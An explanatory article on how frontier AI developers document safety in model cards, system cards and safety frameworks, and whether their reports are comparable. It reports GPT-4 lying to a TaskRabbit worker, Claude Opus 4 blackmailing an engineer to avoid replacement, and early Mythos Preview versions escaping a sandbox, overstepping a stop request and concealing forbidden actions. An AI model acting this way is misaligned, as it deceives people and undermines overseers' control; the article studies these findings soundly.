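# How frontier AI developers document safety, and whether their reports can be compared

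## What safety documents do frontier AI developers publish?

Frontier AI developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. When they release a model, they usually publish a document that describes it, gives test results, lists known faults and explains which dangers they looked for. These documents are most often called "model cards" or "system cards", and they run from a page or two to more than two hundred pages. "Model report" is a convenient general name for any such document that covers a single release.

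Companies publish many of these documents under commitments they have made. After Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, Fortune (2025) compared the omission with two such commitments. The first, a G7 code of conduct, commits companies to report publicly on their advanced systems' capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses. The second, which Google made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, is similar but also promises transparency about its risk assessments. Both are worded so generally that each company can choose its own tests, layout and level of detail.

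### From model cards to system cards

The model card came out of research on bias in machine learning. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu et al., 2018) proposed that every released model come with a record of one to two pages. The proposal responded to cases like that of Joy Buolamwini, an MIT graduate student who found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that computer vision systems made disproportionate errors on some groups, including darker-skinned women. Such errors had come to light only after the systems were in use and the people they harmed complained. Makers of electronic components, by contrast, already supplied datasheets showing how a part performed under different test conditions.

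The proposed card has nine sections. The first two cover basic details (who made the model, when, which version) and the intended use, including uses the developer advises against. For example, the paper includes a sample warning against use on texts shorter than 100 tokens (words or pieces of words). The remaining sections cover the factors that might change performance, the metrics, the evaluation data, the training data, the results, ethical considerations and caveats. The results are the central section. A card for a program that detects smiles would give separate error rates for men and women, older and younger people, and combinations such as older women, because a single overall rate can hide that the program hardly works for one group.

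From the start, Mitchell and colleagues expected that if model cards became standard, prospective users could make well-informed comparisons between models. But *Model Cards* let developers tailor the sections, give only minimal information on training data where more was impossible, and withhold proprietary techniques. As *A framework for fostering transparency in shared artificial intelligence models* (2021) points out, Mitchell and colleagues also acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on the honesty of the person who writes it. The format still spread, and *What's documented in AI?* (2024) analysed about 32,000 cards.

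A card that covers one model is poorly suited to a product that contains many. *System Cards and the Public Form of AI Accountability* (Samadi, 2026) traces the public-facing system card to a prototype that Meta introduced in 2022 to explain how Instagram ranks posts in a user's feed. That ranking depends on several models, the procedures that connect them and product decisions, so Meta described the whole system. OpenAI published a similar document that year for DALL-E 2, its image generator, and the GPT-4 System Card in March 2023.

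The subject matter also changed with GPT-4. Its card covers confident false statements, harmful content, bias, help with cyberattacks, and the possibility that a model could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. Samadi reports that more than fifty experts took part in the testing. OpenAI described how it had addressed the problems they found, for example with further training and classifiers (programs that sort text into categories, here to catch harmful requests or answers). While a 2019 model card described how well a model worked and for whom, the GPT-4 card also described how the company had tested and constrained the product before releasing it to the public.

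The terms "model card" and "system card" have no fixed meanings, so a document's title is a poor guide to its contents. Samadi notes that Google DeepMind often uses "model card" for documents with the safety testing and risk classifications that OpenAI would put in a system card, and that the researchers Gursoy and Kakadiaris had used "system card" for an audit scorecard for automated decisions in public policy.

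### What each document covers

It is more useful to sort the documents by subject. A safety framework is a company's standing policy on which capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. Examples include Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Companies revise these policies, so two reports published a year apart by the same company may apply different rules. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page, for example, lists four versions of its framework between May 2024 and April 2026.

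A model report describes how a developer applied such a policy, or some other set of tests, to one release. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) covers the model's potential for abuse, its worrying tendencies, and its "dual-use" abilities, which can serve both peaceful and harmful ends. Some model reports rely on earlier ones for details. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, for example, refers the reader to the Gemini 3 Pro card for the model's architecture and training data.

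A risk report is broader in scope. It gives an overall judgement of how much danger a company's models pose, based on several kinds of evidence, and may cover several models together. Unlike the other documents, a regulatory filing is written for a public authority under a legal duty, and the public may see only part of it or none of it. Some documents look like regulatory filings but aren't. For example, a 28-page report by Google appears on a transparency site run by the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation with no power to regulate AI companies. The report describes in general terms how Google tests its models and when it may call in outside evaluators.

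Google published several of these documents for Gemini 4 Argon, which it released in the autumn of 2026. *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced the model on 30 September. Google at first gave access only to trusted cybersecurity partners because of the model's skill at finding software flaws (The Indian Express, *What is Gemini 4 Argon*). On 13 October Kavukcuoglu announced access for developers, businesses and consumers. Google published a blog post on the model's safety the same day, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026). Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page also gives that date for Argon's model card, and a separate safety and security report is dated October 2026. The AI commentator Zvi, who reviewed the card and the report, puts the card at 14 pages and the report at 217.

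Google says its safety reports contain the full results and its model cards summarise them. According to Zvi, the model card covers the kinds of training data, the hardware, benchmark scores, intended uses, general limitations and a brief summary of the dangerous-capability findings. On testers' attempts to provoke bad behaviour, it states only that results "satisfied required launch thresholds", which readers cannot check. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), the chapter on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons alone fills about twelve pages, nearly as many as the whole model card. It covers threat scenarios, the assessment against Google's thresholds, outside testing, and whether the model noticed that it was being tested and underperformed on purpose.

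The thresholds come from the standing framework, so a reader has to open a third document to learn what a verdict on Argon means. The long report also contains two "holistic" assessments, one on the risk of humans losing control of the model and one on the automation of AI research. These resemble a risk report, though they appear in a report on a single release, and the document types overlap in practice.

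### Capability, risk and safeguards

These documents share a vocabulary, illustrated here with a running example from biology. Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model could help someone with an ordinary science education make a biological weapon. The ability to give that help is a *capability*. An *evaluation* is any test of that capability, such as multiple-choice questions about laboratory methods or a trial in which volunteers use the model to plan harmless stand-in tasks.

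A score from such a test means little without a *baseline*, a result to compare it with. Suppose volunteers using the model complete 60% of the steps correctly. That is alarming if volunteers with only a search engine complete 20%, but not if they complete 58%. The documents call the extra help from the model "uplift". A baseline can also come from a panel of experts or an earlier model, and the choice affects how a result looks. Zvi complains that Google switched between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro as the comparison for Argon, in a way that ensured Argon always came out ahead. He found the clearest case in the results on sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its user.

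*Elicitation* is testers' effort to draw out everything a model can do. A model that fails a biology task on a single try may succeed with a search tool, better instructions, more computing time or fifty attempts. A model trained to refuse dangerous questions may fail only because it refuses, so testers often use a version that rarely or never refuses. Readers need to know how hard the testers tried to tell whether a low score means that the model lacks the ability or that the test failed to bring it out.

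*Risk* is broader than capability because it depends on who might misuse the model, how likely they are to try, how much the model would add to their chances of success and how much damage would follow. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, which covers an earlier model, describes how the company looked for scenarios in which the model could give an attacker meaningful uplift and so increase the expected harm on a severe scale. The company drew on published literature, case studies, expert surveys and its own staff's judgement. It conceded that the estimates were highly uncertain because there is so little historical data, and used them mainly to prioritise scenarios.

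A *safeguard* is anything that lowers the risk from a capable model. Examples include training the model to refuse dangerous requests, running a classifier that blocks dangerous answers, and securing the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) against theft. A more capable model can be less dangerous than a weaker one if it has better safeguards. Suppose model A would raise an attacker's chance of success by ten percentage points, but its safeguards stop 99 of every 100 attackers from getting that help. Model B would raise the chance by only two points but has no safeguards. Averaged over all attackers, A raises the chance of success by 0.1 points and B raises it by two, which is twenty times as much. But if someone publishes a reliable way around A's safeguards, or steals its weights and removes the protections, A becomes five times as dangerous as B.

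In 2025, Anthropic switched on stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution. It explained that the model's test scores had improved so much that it could no longer confidently rule out that the model would help people with a basic science background develop such weapons, though it had not shown that the model would. Similarly, in the most important sentence of its summary of the Argon findings, which Zvi quotes, Google wrote that it "cannot rule out the unmitigated model approaching" several capability levels, including one for help with biological weapons. "Unmitigated" means without safeguards, so the sentence concerns capability. The risk from the released product also depends on the safeguards, which the safety report evaluates in a separate chapter about fifty pages later.

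Developers have stated their conclusions about risk in four main ways. They have printed examples of what a model did when testers pushed it, as OpenAI did for GPT-4. They have described a dangerous ability in advance, as a capability threshold, and then declared whether a model has reached it. They have assigned a model a level in each area of danger, such as OpenAI's "Low", "Medium" and "High". More recently, they have written long arguments that a model or its protections are safe enough. For example, Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) argues that the company's CBRN safeguards meet its own standard.

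### What makes two reports comparable

Two reports are comparable on some point when their authors measured the same thing, under the same conditions, and gave enough detail for a reader to check that they did. Reports can meet any two of these requirements without meeting the third.

Developers' reports share headings, which can make their measurements seem more alike than they are. Under "biological risk", one developer may report a model's answers to exam questions and another the performance of volunteers in a laboratory. A model could do well on the exam questions without helping the volunteers. Samadi also distinguishes between kinds of evidence: a benchmark score supports a claim about a specified task, a fault found by testers proves that the fault exists but not how common it is, and a statement that a safety board reviewed the release shows only that the company followed a procedure.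 If three companies each report a different one of these, their results cannot be meaningfully compared.

Test conditions include how testers elicited the model's capabilities, what baseline they used, whether the safeguards were on, and which version of the model they had. xAI says it ran all its evaluations of Grok 4 Fast on a "near-final" version. The difference from the released model may have been trivial, but readers can allow for it only because xAI disclosed it.

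Detail is the hardest of the three to get, and even a long report can lack it. Zvi read Argon's 217 pages and wrote that he often found scores he had no way to interpret. Developers have good reason to omit some details. Anthropic redacted its published safeguards report partly because the full text could help attackers, and a complete account of a biological weapons test would raise the same problem. Developers omit other details to protect trade secrets or avoid embarrassment, and outside readers usually cannot tell which reason applies.

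## What do narrative examples tell a reader?

A narrative example is a prompt, an answer or a longer episode that a developer picks from its testing and prints in a report. It requires no threshold or grading scale, so developers could use such examples before they had either.

OpenAI was already making release decisions on informal grounds in 2019. That February it announced GPT-2, a model that could write coherent prose on a given subject, but withheld the full version over "safety and security concerns", according to the blog post *Anthropic Wrote 244 Pages About Their AI Model* (2026). It released smaller versions first and the largest in November. OpenAI had not decided in advance which capabilities would make a model too dangerous to release. It still had not done so when it released GPT-4 four years later, and it explained that model's dangers largely through examples.

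### The GPT-4 system card

OpenAI (2023) attached a system card to its technical report on GPT-4, published that March. The *GPT-4 System Card* covers twelve areas of risk, including weapons, privacy and the possibility that releasing GPT-4 would speed up a race between AI companies.

The most noticeable feature of the GPT-4 System Card is a series of paired answers from two versions of the model to the same prompt. OpenAI trained the first version, "GPT-4-early", to follow instructions but gave it few protections. It trained the second, "GPT-4-launch", further to be helpful and harmless. When asked where to find unlicensed guns for sale, the early version named websites, while the launch version apologised and declined. OpenAI printed similar pairs on self-harm, money laundering and recruitment for terrorist groups. Some pairs show only a partial improvement. When asked for a program that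 calculates attractiveness from gender and race, the launch version warned that attractiveness is subjective but still wrote the program.

More than fifty outside experts tested GPT-4 by area of risk, and OpenAI reported most of their findings in prose. Testers studying weapons put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. But its answers were often too vague to use, and the testers could not get it to design new biochemical substances. In cybersecurity, it could explain flaws in short pieces of code but was poor at building attacks that exploited them. OpenAI conceded that its choice of testers had probably shaped the results. Most had ties to English-speaking Western countries, and many had advanced degrees or industry experience, so the system card may give more attention to dangers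 that academics and AI companies already had in mind.

The best-known example came from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself to other computers and gather resources without human help. One task used TaskRabbit, a service for hiring people to do small jobs. GPT-4 messaged a worker to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked, half-jokingly, whether it was a robot. ARC had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker it had a vision impairment, and the worker solved the puzzle.

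ARC nevertheless found the versions it tested ineffective at copying themselves and acquiring resources, and OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 was probably not yet capable of doing so. The finding was provisional because ARC could not train the model for its tasks or test the final version, which was better at some of the things that had limited the earlier ones. OpenAI wrote that ARC would have to do both before anyone could reliably judge the launch version. Press coverage focused on the episode rather than the finding. In the headline of *‘No, I’m not a robot’*, The Independent reported that ChatGPT's successor "tricks worker into thinking it is human".

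Overall, OpenAI concluded that its protections had made GPT-4 significantly safer but were limited and in some cases brittle. It described the release as a balance between minimising risk, enabling good uses and learning from how people used the model. It gave no overall risk level and did not state how much danger would have been too much. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) places the GPT-4 card in an early phase of safety reporting that relied on vivid examples and accounts of protections, and contrasts it with OpenAI's later card for GPT-4o, which rated that model's overall risk "medium".

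### What one episode can establish

An example proves that a behaviour is possible. The CAPTCHA episode showed that a language model could deceive a person to finish a task. An example also gives the reader a much better idea of the behaviour than a label such as "deception". GPT-4's lie was short and plausible, and it exploited the worker's sympathy. Anyone who has to design a test for deception, or spot it in a product, can use those details.

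One episode can't establish how often a behaviour happens. The reader also needs to know how many runs there were and how many of them produced the behaviour. Suppose model A threatens a user once in 10 runs of a test, and model B once in 10,000. Each developer prints the transcript of its one threat, and the two transcripts read alike. At those rates, if a million people put each model in a similar situation, A would threaten about 100,000 of them and B about 100. With only ten runs, though, A's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.3% to 45%.

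A narrative example cannot show that one developer's model is worse than another's, partly because some developers search harder for misbehaviour than others. Suppose two models each misbehave once in 1,000 runs on average. A developer that runs its model 10 times has about a 1% chance of seeing the behaviour, while one that runs its model 10,000 times is almost certain to see it. The second developer will almost certainly have an example to publish and the first probably won't, even though the models misbehave at the same rate.

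OpenAI acknowledged these limits, warning that it had "cherry picked" its examples to illustrate particular concerns and calling for concrete measurements of how prevalent such behaviours are across different models. It also reported that, on a standard set of prompts that tend to draw out offensive text, GPT-4 produced toxic answers 0.73% of the time, compared with 6.48% for GPT-3.5. GPT-4 was also 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to respond to requests for forbidden content. But the paired answers compare GPT-4-early with GPT-4-launch, so these figures don't show how typical the pairs are. A refusal in a printed pair proves only that the launch version refused that prompt, and OpenAI included examples in which users could still get the launch version to produce bigoted text.

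### Blackmail and reckless actions

Developers have since adopted thresholds, risk levels and many more numerical tests, but they still include narrative examples. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 describes one that drew wide attention. Testers had Opus 4 act as an assistant at a fictional company and told it to consider the long-term consequences of its actions for its goals. Emails in the scenario implied that a new model would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Opus 4 often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead. It did so in 84% of runs even when the emails described the new model as more capable and sharing its values, and more often when they implied that the new model had different values.

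Anthropic reported how often the blackmail occurred, whereas OpenAI gave no frequency in the CAPTCHA story. But Anthropic's figure holds only for this scenario, which it designed so that the model could either blackmail the engineer or accept its replacement. When Opus 4 had other options, it strongly preferred ethical ones, such as emailing pleas to the people in charge. Elsewhere in the card, Anthropic describes extreme actions of this kind as "rare and difficult to elicit", though more common than in its earlier models. That description can be consistent with the 84% rate, because Anthropic measured the rate in a situation built to provoke blackmail.

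The conditions are easily lost. PC Gamer's *Anthropic says its Claude AI will resort to blackmail* put the 84% in its headline without them. The headline also quoted outside testers from Apollo Research, who had found more strategic deception than in any other leading model they had studied. They had tested an early version of Opus 4 that was far too willing to follow harmful instructions. Anthropic believed the final version behaved roughly like other models already in use, but had no results for it on Apollo's tests.

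A less dramatic passage in the same card is more useful for comparison. Anthropic examined whether Opus 4 noticed that its test situations were artificial. It printed the clearest case, in which the model told its conversation partner that their exchange rested on a fictional premise. It also reported that an automated search had found 5 possible cases in 414 Opus 4 transcripts. In the same simulated settings, the search had found 3 for Claude Sonnet 3.5, 7 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 18 for Claude Sonnet 4. The quotation shows what such a remark looks like, and the counts show that Sonnet 4 made them more often than Opus 4 did.

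Anthropic used episodes again in April 2026 for Claude Mythos Preview, which it withheld from general release largely because of the model's hacking skills. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) opens its assessment of the model's behaviour with a section on rare "reckless actions", which the forum post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* reproduces. In one test, a simulated user told an early version to try to escape from a sealed-off computer and send a message to the researcher in charge. It succeeded, and the researcher received its email while eating a sandwich in a park. Without being asked, the model also posted details of what it had done on several obscure but public websites. When a researcher asked an early version to stop one test job, it shut down similar jobs belonging to every other user. In a few cases, early versions took actions they appeared to recognise as forbidden and then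 tried to conceal them.

These attempts at concealment made up less than 0.001% of interactions during internal testing. Anthropic found no clear case in the final version, and all the severe incidents also came from earlier versions. The episodes show how much damage a single failure by a very capable model could do, which a reader couldn't learn from the rate alone. That potential damage is why Anthropic could call Mythos Preview its best-aligned model so far and still describe its rare failures as very concerning. The gap between the 0.001% and Opus 4's 84% doesn't measure how much safer Mythos Preview was, because Anthropic took the first figure from a broad range of internal use and the second from a scenario designed to bring out blackmail.

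Readers also have to decide what each episode is an example of. A commenter on the forum post thought that shutting down other people's jobs looked like ordinary carelessness and had little connection to the attempts at concealment. The same card has a new "Impressions" section, where Anthropic's staff contributed outputs they found striking, revealing or amusing. The company said it added the section because formal tests often miss the subtler parts of a model's character.

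### The cost of disclosure

One complaint about this kind of reporting is that it makes candid developers look worse than silent ones. The coverage of Opus 4 lends this some support. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) explained that Anthropic had placed the model under stronger protections mainly because it might contribute to weapons development, but the headline was about deception and blackmail. Google's short card for Gemini 4 Argon has only a single line on attempts to provoke bad behaviour, which gives a headline writer nothing comparable.

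Later evidence suggests that the blackmail story reflected differences in what developers disclosed more than differences between their models. The programmer Simon Willison, in *Agentic Misalignment*, reports that Anthropic went on to test 16 models and emphasised that the problem was not unique to its own. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but anyone who had ranked developers by the episodes they published would have had little basis for doing so.

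Developers also get bad publicity when their safety reports are late or missing. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic released Opus 4 with a full safety report while critics were faulting Google and OpenAI for late or missing ones. This publicity is milder, since a missing report gives the public nothing frightening to remember about the model. Still, the blackmail headlines did not stop Anthropic from publishing the Mythos Preview episodes a year later.

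The best reason to keep publishing episodes is that they can reveal problems that no test yet covers. Early versions of Opus 4 sometimes referred to Jones Foods, an invented chicken company, and to instructions to play down animal welfare that nobody had given them. Anthropic traced this to about 150,000 transcripts from one of its own published experiments, which had entered the training data without the text that explained the fictional setting. The model had learned to fill in what was missing. No one is likely to have written a test for this in advance. In other episodes, early versions followed plainly harmful instructions, including one to look for weapons-grade nuclear material. While investigating, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only set of training examples that dealt with such instructions.

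Once a developer knows about a behaviour, it can measure how often it occurs. OpenAI used its experts' findings on GPT-4 to decide which automatic tests to build. By the time it published the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic had two tests for destructive actions, one on simulated computer systems and one that re-ran parts of coding sessions. If a developer has such a test but reports only the episode, it is withholding a number that its readers need.

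## How do thresholds and risk levels turn test results into a verdict?

A company needs a threshold to judge from a test result whether it should release a model. If it sets the threshold only after seeing the results, it can easily rationalise a release. Most frontier developers therefore set thresholds in advance, in their safety frameworks. METR, a testing organisation that began as part of ARC, compared twelve such policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and found capability thresholds in nine.

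### From a threat to a release decision

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers every step of the process. It begins with a threat model, an account of how an AI model could contribute to severe harm. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or seriously injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. One such threat is that terrorists with little training could use a model to make a known biological or chemical weapon.

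A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology and chemistry if it can give a novice meaningful help in creating a known threat, beyond what the tools of 2021 could offer. A novice is anyone with a basic technical background in a relevant field. Testing this directly would mean asking novices to build weapons, so OpenAI uses substitute tests. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) includes one called TroubleshootingBench. Scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 laboratory procedures based on ones they had used themselves. For each procedure, they wrote three questions in which a subtle mistake makes the experiment fail, and the model has to find and correct the mistake.

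The next step is to set a cut-off. Twelve experts answered the TroubleshootingBench questions, and OpenAI took their 80th-percentile score, 36.4%, as its "indicative threshold". OpenAI tests a version of the model that hardly ever refuses, and counts any remaining refusals as successes when judging whether the model has crossed a threshold.

A score above the cut-off is only a warning sign. OpenAI's staff report the results to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from across the company. The group weighs all the evidence, including how reliable the tests are. It can make a determination, which is a conclusion on whether the model has crossed the threshold, or ask for a "deep dive", such as a laboratory study or tests by outside experts.

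If the model has crossed the High threshold, OpenAI must put safeguards in place before release. The group judges whether they "sufficiently minimize" the risk and makes a recommendation. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then decides, and the board can reverse the decision.

OpenAI's assessment of GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model it released in February 2026, shows how test results lead to a risk level in cybersecurity. OpenAI studied past cyberattacks that caused severe harm and found that each had required three skills: finding advanced software flaws, automating an attack from start to finish, and operating consistently enough to spread the damage or avoid detection. It matched a test to each skill. A model must pass all three tests to be rated High, but OpenAI doesn't consider passing sufficient, because the tests leave out factors such as defenders who notice an attack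 and respond. Earlier models had failed at least one test. OpenAI had described GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as very capable in cybersecurity but below High, and had found GPT-5.2-Codex not consistent enough. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, and OpenAI treated it as High because the company could no longer rule out that level.

On two of the tests, though, the new model and its predecessor scored almost the same. They did equally well on professional hacking challenges. On CVE-Bench, which measures how reliably a model can break into web applications, GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90% and GPT-5.2-Codex 87%. OpenAI ran 34 of these challenges three times each, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102 and could easily be due to chance. Because a threshold turns a gradual improvement into a yes or a no, two models on opposite sides of it may be very similar.

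### OpenAI's first framework and GPT-4o

OpenAI's original scheme, the *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), graded each model Low, Medium, High or Critical in four areas: cybersecurity, CBRN weapons, persuasion and model autonomy. In persuasion, for example, a Low model could write material about as convincing as a low-quality article. A Medium model could match typical human-written content, such as an opinion piece from a reputable news source. A High model could be as persuasive as someone who changes opinion across a whole country, and a Critical one could convince almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI admitted that its thresholds were speculative.

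Each area received two grades, one for the model without safeguards and one with them. OpenAI could release a model only if every grade with safeguards was Medium or below, and could develop it further only if every such grade was High or below. If any area was graded High or Critical without safeguards, the company also had to tighten security to prevent theft of the model.

OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) shows the scheme in use. OpenAI tested how persuasive the model was in text and in speech. In the text study, people read articles by GPT-4o or chatted with it, and OpenAI compared the effect on their political opinions with that of articles by professional writers. GPT-4o was not more persuasive overall, but it did better than the professionals' articles in three of twelve comparisons. The voice study surveyed more than 3,800 people. GPT-4o's audio clips shifted opinion 78% as much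 as human clips did, and conversations with it shifted opinion 65% as much as conversations with a person.

OpenAI had set its cut-offs in advance, and they put voice at Low and text just inside Medium. The results in all four areas follow.

| Area | Selected results for GPT-4o | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | With ten attempts at each task, solved 19% of school-level hacking challenges, none at college level and 1% at professional level | Low |
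| CBRN weapons | 69% on questions about practical laboratory knowledge and troubleshooting, using the consensus of ten answers | Low |
| Persuasion | Text: beat professional writers in 3 of 12 comparisons. Voice: 78% (clips) and 65% (conversations) of the human effect | Medium (text), Low (voice) |
| Model autonomy | No successes in 100 trials of copying itself and acquiring resources, though it completed some of the steps | Low |

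The Safety Advisory Group recommended grading GPT-4o "borderline medium" for persuasion and Low in every other area. The overall grade was the highest grade in any area, so GPT-4o was graded Medium.

Taking the highest grade makes sense because an average would hide serious dangers. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon would be no safer for being bad at hacking. But the rule makes the overall grade a poor summary. GPT-4o was graded Medium overall only because its political writing, one of two forms of persuasion considered, narrowly crossed the Medium threshold in one area. A model that was nearly High in all four areas would also have been graded Medium. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* reports that OpenAI gave its later model o1-preview the same grade because it could help experts plan how to reproduce known biological threats.

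OpenAI graded both 19% in hacking and 69% in biology as Low, so a reader can't work out the scores even from the separate grades. The persuasion grades also depended heavily on where OpenAI set its thresholds. Its definition of Medium included being about as persuasive as a conversation with a randomly chosen person. OpenAI decided that 65% of the human effect fell short of that, but another company could have called it comparable. How much three wins out of twelve means depends on whether OpenAI counted every lead or only statistically clear ones.

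None of this affected the release. OpenAI gave GPT-4o these grades before accounting for any safeguards, and its framework let it release a Medium model as freely as a Low one. If text persuasion had been graded Low, the overall grade would have changed, but OpenAI would have had the same obligations.

### High and Critical

In April 2025 OpenAI dropped the two lower grades, explaining that they had played no operational part in its work. It kept High and Critical and now applies them to biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A High capability significantly increases an existing danger, while a Critical one creates a new kind of danger. OpenAI does not give models an overall grade. For example, it reported GPT-5.3-Codex as High in biology and cybersecurity, and below High in self-improvement.

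OpenAI has also changed what "High" means and how it affects release. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI could not release a model that was still High with its safeguards on. In the current framework, High describes what the model can do without safeguards, and OpenAI may release it if the safeguards are good enough. The company used to check its safeguards by repeating the dangerous-capability tests on the protected model. It now calls this flawed and assesses each safeguard separately. A protected model's low score may reflect only its refusals, which a determined user can sometimes get past.

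When a model reaches High, OpenAI's duties depend on the area. In biology and chemistry, OpenAI must protect the model against theft and, before releasing it outside the company, against misuse. In cybersecurity, it must also guard against misalignment, meaning a model that acts against its developers' intentions. In self-improvement, it must protect the model only against theft. If a model reaches Critical in any of the three areas, OpenAI must halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard.

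Most of these thresholds are described in words, but one of the tests for Critical self-improvement includes numbers. A model meets it if it brings about an improvement as large as the one from OpenAI's o1 to o3 in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, and the company can keep up that pace for several months.

The April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework still appears to be the latest. In May 2026 OpenAI added the *Frontier Governance Framework*, a document on legal compliance. In it, OpenAI stated that the Preparedness Framework would continue to define the company's own approach to the most serious risks. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it would revise the Preparedness Framework.

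### Other developers' schemes

Since 2023, Anthropic has used AI Safety Levels, which are sets of protections numbered from weaker to stronger. A model needs the next level when it reaches a capability threshold. In version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, the CBRN-3 threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. A model that reached this threshold needed Level 3 protections. The CBRN-4 threshold was the ability to substantially help a moderately well-funded state weapons programme. Anthropic's "Level 3" therefore refers to how well a model is protected, while OpenAI's "High" refers to what a model can do. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 with a policy that relies more on written risk reports.

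Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. To set them, it identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm and the minimum abilities the model would need to do so. In version 3.0 of its framework, a model reached the first level for CBRN weapons if its help to attackers with low to medium resources raised the expected harm on a severe scale. Google also sets alert thresholds below these levels, because a model can improve between rounds of testing. A model that triggers an alert may not have reached the level, but it is close enough for Google to examine it more thoroughly and prepare protections. Google published a newer version of the framework in April 2026.

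Meta's framework, as it stood in December 2025, starts from catastrophic outcomes. One is the spread of known medium-impact biological and chemical weapons to people with low or moderate skill. For each outcome, Meta lists threat scenarios, such as a small group learning to carry out complex laboratory work. A model's risk level depends on how much it would help someone carry out a scenario. The model is Critical if it would "uniquely enable" a scenario that could lead to catastrophe, and Meta commits to stopping development if it can't reduce the risk. Because of the word "uniquely", a very capable model might not count as Critical if attackers could get the same help elsewhere.

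xAI relies more on numbers. METR found that xAI and Magic, a smaller developer, emphasised quantitative benchmarks far more than most of the others. A numerical limit, such as a maximum share of dangerous requests that a model may answer, leaves little room for argument once the result is in. But the company still has to choose the test and the limit, and a model can pass a test that is too easy or that resembles its training. xAI also left itself some freedom by describing its thresholds as ones that it "may utilize".

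### How far a level binds the company

OpenAI says a model rated High "must have" sufficient safeguards before release, but the same document gives the company's leadership wide discretion. Leadership appoints the members of the Safety Advisory Group and can act without the group's involvement. If another developer releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable protections, OpenAI may lower its own, but only if the overall risk doesn't meaningfully rise. It must also announce the change and stay more protective than the other developer.

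Under OpenAI's framework, a release depends on whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what that means in practice. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the AI Lab Watch blog, called the new version clearly better than the old one but criticized its sections on safeguards for setting no level of assurance. This is a serious gap, because one executive might want to be 99% sure that the safeguards work and another might settle for 70%, and both could call the risk sufficiently minimized.

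*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) argues that OpenAI's wording only requests evaluations and lets the chief executive decide whether they happen. This claim is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement that every model within the framework's scope goes through its automated tests before deployment. The paper's criticism of enforcement is stronger, because the framework gives nobody outside the company the power to require anything.

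### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity, which triggered the duties attached to that rating. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a page for software developers, described some of the new safeguards. OpenAI had trained the model to refuse plainly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords. Automatic monitors looked for suspicious activity and sent risky requests to a less capable model. These measures protect against customers who misuse the model, but the Midas Project, a watchdog group, argued that OpenAI had omitted the required protections against the model itself.

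The disagreement is about one row of a table in the framework. One column lists the safeguards that a High cybersecurity model calls for, including safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment", meaning heavy use by OpenAI's own staff. That entry doesn't mention autonomy. In a neighbouring column on risks, OpenAI wrote that such a model, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, could get past the company's sandboxes and monitoring and so undermine its control of every other risk. Long-range autonomy is the ability to carry out, without human direction, a series of actions long enough for something like a serious cyberattack.

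OpenAI argued that the two columns should be read together, because the misalignment safeguards address a risk that arises only when a model also has long-range autonomy, an ability GPT-5.3-Codex had not demonstrated. This is a reasonable account of what the safeguards are for, and it fits OpenAI's general method of identifying how harm could occur and then choosing safeguards to match. The word "guidelines" in the column heading also suggests some flexibility.

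The critics' reading follows the wording of the duty more closely. OpenAI made that duty conditional on large-scale internal use and could have added autonomy as a second condition. An appendix also supports the critics. It lists several ways to show that a model's misalignment risk is under control, including tests showing that the model can't act autonomously. On that basis, OpenAI could meet the requirement by showing a lack of autonomy, but it would still have to produce the evidence. A separate table on long-range autonomy is less clear. It calls for a report on misalignment safeguards "if a model has High or Critical capabilities" in any area, which could cover every High model or only those that also have long-range autonomy.

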